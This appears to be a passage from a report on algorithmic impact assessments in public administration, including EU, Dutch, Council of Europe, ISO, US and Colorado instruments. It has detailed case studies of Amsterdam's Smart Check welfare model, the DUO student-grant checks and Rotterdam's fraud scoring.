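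The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs. The version of the article on Mishcon de Reya's website requires the deployer to send the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. The AI Office is to supply a template. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements that such a template could contain.

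Unlike the procedure above, Article 27 does not require the deployer to consider alternatives or consult affected groups. The Act mentions such consultation only in its preamble, as something deployers could do where appropriate. Article 27 also does not require the regulator to approve the assessment before deployment.

EU data protection law has stronger enforcement and already applies to private employers. An organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk must carry out a data protection impact assessment. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it must consult the data protection authority, which can prohibit the use. However, Reisman and colleagues point out that organisations do not have to publish these assessments. The organisation also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consultation.

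### Four other instruments

The Dutch human-rights assessment, known as IAMA, is a discussion guide that researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials, lawyers and data scientists work through the system's purpose, data and planned use together. If the system interferes with a fundamental right, they ask whether it serves its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. The fraud model might fail the test of less intrusive methods if reminders and tax records prevent as many overpayments. Unlike Canada's method, IAMA does not let points for an audit trail offset that failure. In 2022 the Dutch parliament called on the government to make such assessments compulsory.

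HUDERIA is an impact assessment method from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. An organisation first analyses the system's context to decide how thorough the assessment should be. It then involves the people concerned, rates each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to reduce it.

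ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives any organisation guidance on when to assess an AI system's impact and how to document the result. It sets no pass mark, and organisations cannot be certified against it.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and assess their impact before using them. A system is broadly high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply or stop using them, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

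| Instrument | Who must act | When | What the public sees | Does a bad result block deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Most federal departments | At the start of design and before launch | The final results | No, but higher levels need senior approval |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use | A summary from public bodies, under the Act's 2024 text | No |
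| EU data protection assessment | Any organisation planning high-risk use of personal data | Before the use begins | Usually nothing | The authority can prohibit the use |
| Dutch IAMA | Nobody, under the guide itself | From the planning stage | Whatever the public body chooses | No |
| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a country requires it | Throughout the system's life | Whatever the organisation chooses | No |
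| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisations that adopt it | When the organisation decides | Whatever the organisation chooses | No |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Before use | A list of AI uses, without the full assessments | Failing to meet the minimum practices does, unless the agency grants a waiver |

### Colorado changes its mind

Of these instruments, only the data protection assessment requires an ordinary private employer to study a hiring model before using it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would also have done so, by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to complete impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

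Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The state replaced it after the federal government and industry complained that it was too prescriptive, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026). The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It drops the old law's impact assessments and duty of care (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers will have to tell people, from January 2027, when they use automated technology in important decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. A person who gets a bad result must receive a plain description of the technology's role within 30 days, and can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

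These rights may help an applicant whose file contains a mistake. They are much less useful against a model that marks applicants down for career breaks, because each rejected woman sees only her own case and her data may be accurate. To detect the bias, someone has to compare results across groups, and the new law no longer requires the deployer to do so.

### Should assessments be binding?

The argument for making assessments compulsory is that the organisation that saves money by using a system seldom bears the harm. If assessment is voluntary, organisations that don't care about claimants may skip it, and their systems need it most. Assessing a system before purchase also gives the deployer bargaining power. Reisman and colleagues want agencies to make vendors waive trade secrecy over testing and unequal effects, which a vendor is far more likely to accept before it has the contract.

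Critics object that organisations assess their own systems. This is a serious weakness in Canada, where the department answers the questions, chooses the reviewer and may pay for the review. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a 2021 paper, calls the Canadian version "checklist-style". When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted stakeholders about its directive, they asked for stronger oversight and better published assessments.

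Publishing the assessments helps a little. A report carried by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses the Canadian assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients. But a lawyer can't tell from the published form whether the answers are true. A regulator could have outsiders rescore a random tenth of all assessments, including those at level I. If a department had understated the risk of five projects, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would be rescored (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). That may be enough to discourage departments from understating risk if the penalty is substantial.

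Another complaint is that assessments are slow. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for the expert review alone. In three more months of random checks, the city would find about 85 fewer overpayments than it would with the model. The usual answer is to match the effort to the stakes, and Reisman and colleagues would allow a minimal update when little has changed. A city can also save time by starting before it chooses a vendor, because the review doesn't hold anything up at that stage.

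Assessments are partly speculative, as critics say, because nobody knows beforehand that exactly 16 families will lose their homes. But much of the assessment relies on facts that are already available. The city's own policy determines whether it suspends payments during an investigation, and the trial measured how often the model flags single parents. Where the assessor has to guess, a number with a stated reason is better than a word like "moderate", because a reviewer can later compare the number with what happened.

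New York's experience with audits suggests that requiring assessments by law would not by itself make them honest. A legislature could instead make the stopping conditions binding. The city would set its limits in public before the trial, and if the model exceeded one, only the elected council could authorise its use, by a recorded vote. The council might still make a bad decision, but claimants would know who made it and what evidence the council had seen.

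## Whether assessments have prevented unequal outcomes

Amsterdam put Smart Check ("Slimme Check" in Dutch), a model for screening welfare applications, through most of the procedure described above, including a trial on live cases and a decision by elected politicians, and then dropped it. Outsiders know the model's history in unusual detail because the city gave journalists the code and documents and ran their tests on its own data, as the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes in *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

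### Amsterdam's safeguards

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and applicants may wait longer for their money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's decision. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

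The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how much each fact about an applicant added to the score. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city's Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human-rights assessment (IAMA) and several other reviews. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

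The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the city still needed test results to know whether the model would treat groups equally.

### The training data and the first test

The city trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model learned little about applicants they had never suspected and could reproduce the caseworkers' prejudices. More than half of the training records had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

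In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. As its measure of fairness, the city chose the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives this measure and three others for the original model:

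| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As a share of all applicants, which was the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 1.3 times as often as Dutch people. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it did so 1.7 times as often, so the city's measure understated the disparity for them.

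The last row favours the non-Dutch group, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The percentages imply that the city considered 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When these rates differ, the measures have to conflict, as they did for COMPAS. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the 60% is too high, and the model wrongly flagged more of them than the table shows.

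### Reweighting and the pilot

The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants, and it did the opposite for the rest. It did not try to correct other disparities.

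The gap by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened, and that the reliability of the model's flags varied more by nationality than before.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model, and the pattern reversed. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, so the pilot can be set beside the old process:

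| Process | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in testing | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Overcorrection could explain the change for nationality, but the weights did not target sex. The applicants may have changed between the test and the pilot, or chance may have contributed. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women. The two-proportion test gives z = 1.4, so the gap could easily be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the ratio would be about the same, but z would be 2.1. Lighthouse Reports has published the pilot's totals by group, so a reviewer can run this test on the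 real figures.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it sent more people to investigators and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city's final evaluation, as summarised on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, concluded that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the pilot applications. If caseworkers did not, Lighthouse Reports and the city were both comparing the pilot with different applicants from an earlier period.

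Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. This is plausible, because the model was trained on a sample in which most people needed investigating. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer flags, but would not necessarily have reduced the disparities.

The outside analysis has limits too. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to trust the totals it sent back. The city could not recreate how it had originally split the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures did not match its bias report.

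### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. Staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, before the first test on recent applications. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

The council's members objected to variables such as year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control over how the city used algorithms. They also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other variables but overruled the council on whether to build the model at all. The city says on its research site that citizen participation "played a crucial role", which is true of the choice of variables.

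Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefit system. Better safeguards might not have persuaded them. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. It also found that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, which is a reason for officials to ask recipients themselves.

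Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting that might leave migrant women in some postcodes worse off. The pilot could not rule this out, because the groups soon become too small to test. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model.

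### Why the city stopped

Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and could not be certain that the model met this requirement. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city council agreed with the alderman's decision in April 2024.

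No model can meet a condition that requires certainty, because no finite test can prove that a model does not discriminate. The caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased, would also have failed that condition. The team could, however, have tested whether the model met a numerical limit.

Groot Wassink also had a political reason for ending the pilot. He told the council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Journalists had been asking for documents since January 2023. The city might have continued the pilot if its staff had seen the same results in private.

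Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers and promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times. The assessment therefore kept a doubtful model out of use but did not make the city's screening fairer than it was in 2019.

### The student grants that nobody checked

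DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used its risk scores on students for over a decade without such a test. The 2024 audit showed that the scoring rule disproportionately affected students of non-European background, and that the home visits did so even more. Holstege and colleagues put the number of students affected at more than 350,000.

Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that the data protection authority found that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm. DUO checked about 21,500 students for fraud between 2013 and 2022. The court cases over reclaimed grants contained warning signs, since students with a migration background were involved in 98% of them and students won one in four, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023, and the minister replaced the risk profile with random checks.

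Redress took longer. In October 2024 a court overturned DUO's decision against one student because the agency had obtained its evidence through indirect discrimination, according to a briefing from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024). The next month the government decided to reverse every financial penalty resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012. Repayments began in September 2025, according to a minister's letter in the official gazette (Officiële Bekendmakingen), by which time a student penalised in 2012 had waited more than twelve years.

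The government has set aside €80 million to compensate students, with up to €2,000 each, on top of the €61 million for returning fines and reclaimed grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. The total of €141 million is more than 260 times what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. The comparison is rough, since DUO's checks were national and lasted over a decade, but it suggests that even an expensive assessment can cost much less than repairing the harm.

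An assessment before launch would probably have revealed part of the inequality. DUO could have run its three-factor rule on existing students and asked Statistics Netherlands for totals by origin, as it did in 2024. That would have shown the twofold difference in risk labels. DUO would have needed a trial that included the staff who chose the addresses to find the larger inequality in home visits.

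### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients by their risk of fraud from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to the web project *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and its training data and found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The model's inputs included recipients' clothing and fluency in Dutch. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often.

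The joint article says the 2023 investigation eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend the model, but according to the other account, the city had stopped using it two years earlier. A review by the city's audit office is more likely to have influenced the decision. The office concluded that attention to ethics in the city's use of algorithms was not yet widespread, according to answers to parliamentary questions published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2021). The timing fits, but it does not prove that the review ended the model's use.

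In 2023 the data protection authority raised concerns that Rotterdam was working on a new version. The city denied this in a letter to its council (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023).

### How many assessments exist and what is in them

Amsterdam's paperwork is unusual. For Bagchi's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments of fraud detection and risk profiling algorithms used since January 2022. European data protection law generally requires an assessment for such systems.

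| Municipality | Response |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen, Utrecht | Sent documents, covering 11 algorithms in total |
| Almere, Eindhoven | Said they used no such algorithms |
| Tilburg | Used some, but had no assessments |
| Breda, The Hague, Rotterdam | Responded too late for the study |

Even the documents that arrived often had gaps. Data protection law requires an organisation to seek its data protection officer's advice, but some assessments did not make clear whether anyone had asked the officer or what the officer had said. Several municipalities struggled to name a legal basis for their system. Bits of Freedom, which de Zwart used to run, campaigns on these issues, but other researchers can check the study by requesting the same documents. The four municipalities whose documents the study covers may also keep better records than the rest, in which case these problems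 are worse overall than the study suggests.

Organisations can also ignore an assessor's advice. Bagchi cites an investigation by the news site Follow the Money, which found that the city of Breda searched for fraud in poor neighbourhoods and made intrusive home visits against the advice of its data protection officer. The city admitted it had known there was no legal basis.

Public registers of algorithms should make such problems easier to find. The Dutch national register listed 1,074 algorithms in September 2025, but registration is voluntary and Breda had registered none. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen in which more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Many registered algorithms do simple jobs that need no such assessment,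 so the 5% is not a compliance rate.

Peljto and colleagues examined two German platforms. They turned a published proposal for a national register into a checklist and marked each item as met, partly met, unmet or impossible to see from outside. The federal government's platform had 115 active systems in May 2026. It has fields for data protection assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. The other platform, which lists 1,305 AI projects, publishes no information about risk assessments. The assessments may exist in government files, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were never done or just not published. The same problem arose with New York's missing hiring audits. State auditors there found potential violations that the city had missed, so official counts of compliance may be too favourable.

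Some evidence suggests that paperwork changes behaviour before anyone outside government reads it. Nieuwenhuizen found that registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. The study describes this reflection but does not show that outcomes became more equal.

A register can also preserve a misleading account. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff, and it leaves out the pilot's results. Another city that read only this entry might decide to build the same system.

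### Why prevention is hard to judge

To know what an assessment prevented, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. No system otherwise identical to Smart Check went into use without an assessment. The DUO and Rotterdam systems are poor comparisons because they became famous for the harm they did, and a fair comparison would also include unassessed systems that harmed nobody.

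Cases of successful prevention are also hard to find. An official who drops an idea after one meeting with claimants may leave no record beyond a calendar entry. Dutch public bodies may register systems still in development but do not have to. The German proposal that Peljto and colleagues used would exclude planned systems, so it would not record any that an assessment had stopped before use. Counting stopped systems would therefore understate the effect of assessments, but crediting assessments with every stopped project would overstate it, because some projects end because of cost or a change of alderman.

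A government could get better evidence by phasing in the requirement. It could randomly choose which departments start first, then have outsiders measure disparities in all new systems the same way. Suppose 30% of unassessed systems treat groups seriously unequally, and assessments cut that to 15%. The formula for sample size gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 118

systems in each group, or more if systems from the same department resemble each other. A national government could manage that, but Amsterdam, with 66 algorithms in the register, could not. The outsiders would also need access to systems whose owners had not assessed them, and Rotterdam's took journalists over a year to get.

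### Two readings of Amsterdam

On one reading, the method worked, because the city found bias before the model affected anyone, tried to fix it, ran a limited pilot, and stopped when the results were bad. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regrets the return to caseworkers, whose decisions are biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and thinks a fair system can only come from trial and error.

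On the other reading, the city should never have started the project. De Zwart says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still carried on with a fundamentally bad idea. The Participation Council had reached the same conclusion without a pilot, 20 months before the alderman did. Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city who had supported the project, now says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate applicants again. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

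The results support the first reading on testing, since the city had approvals from three reviewers but learned about the bias from its own measurements. However, one failed model does not show that every such model will fail. Even if the model had been perfectly fair, a pilot could not have resolved the council's objection that checking everyone was disproportionate.

That objection should have led the city to look harder at alternatives. According to its own documents, 95% of applications were unclear or incomplete. Bagchi asks why the city did not fix that first, since a clearer form might have made the model unnecessary. De Zwart would rather have an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system would still need an assessment. Another Amsterdam project used personal data to fight poverty, and staff wrote in the minutes of its ethics review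 that they were still looking for a legal basis.
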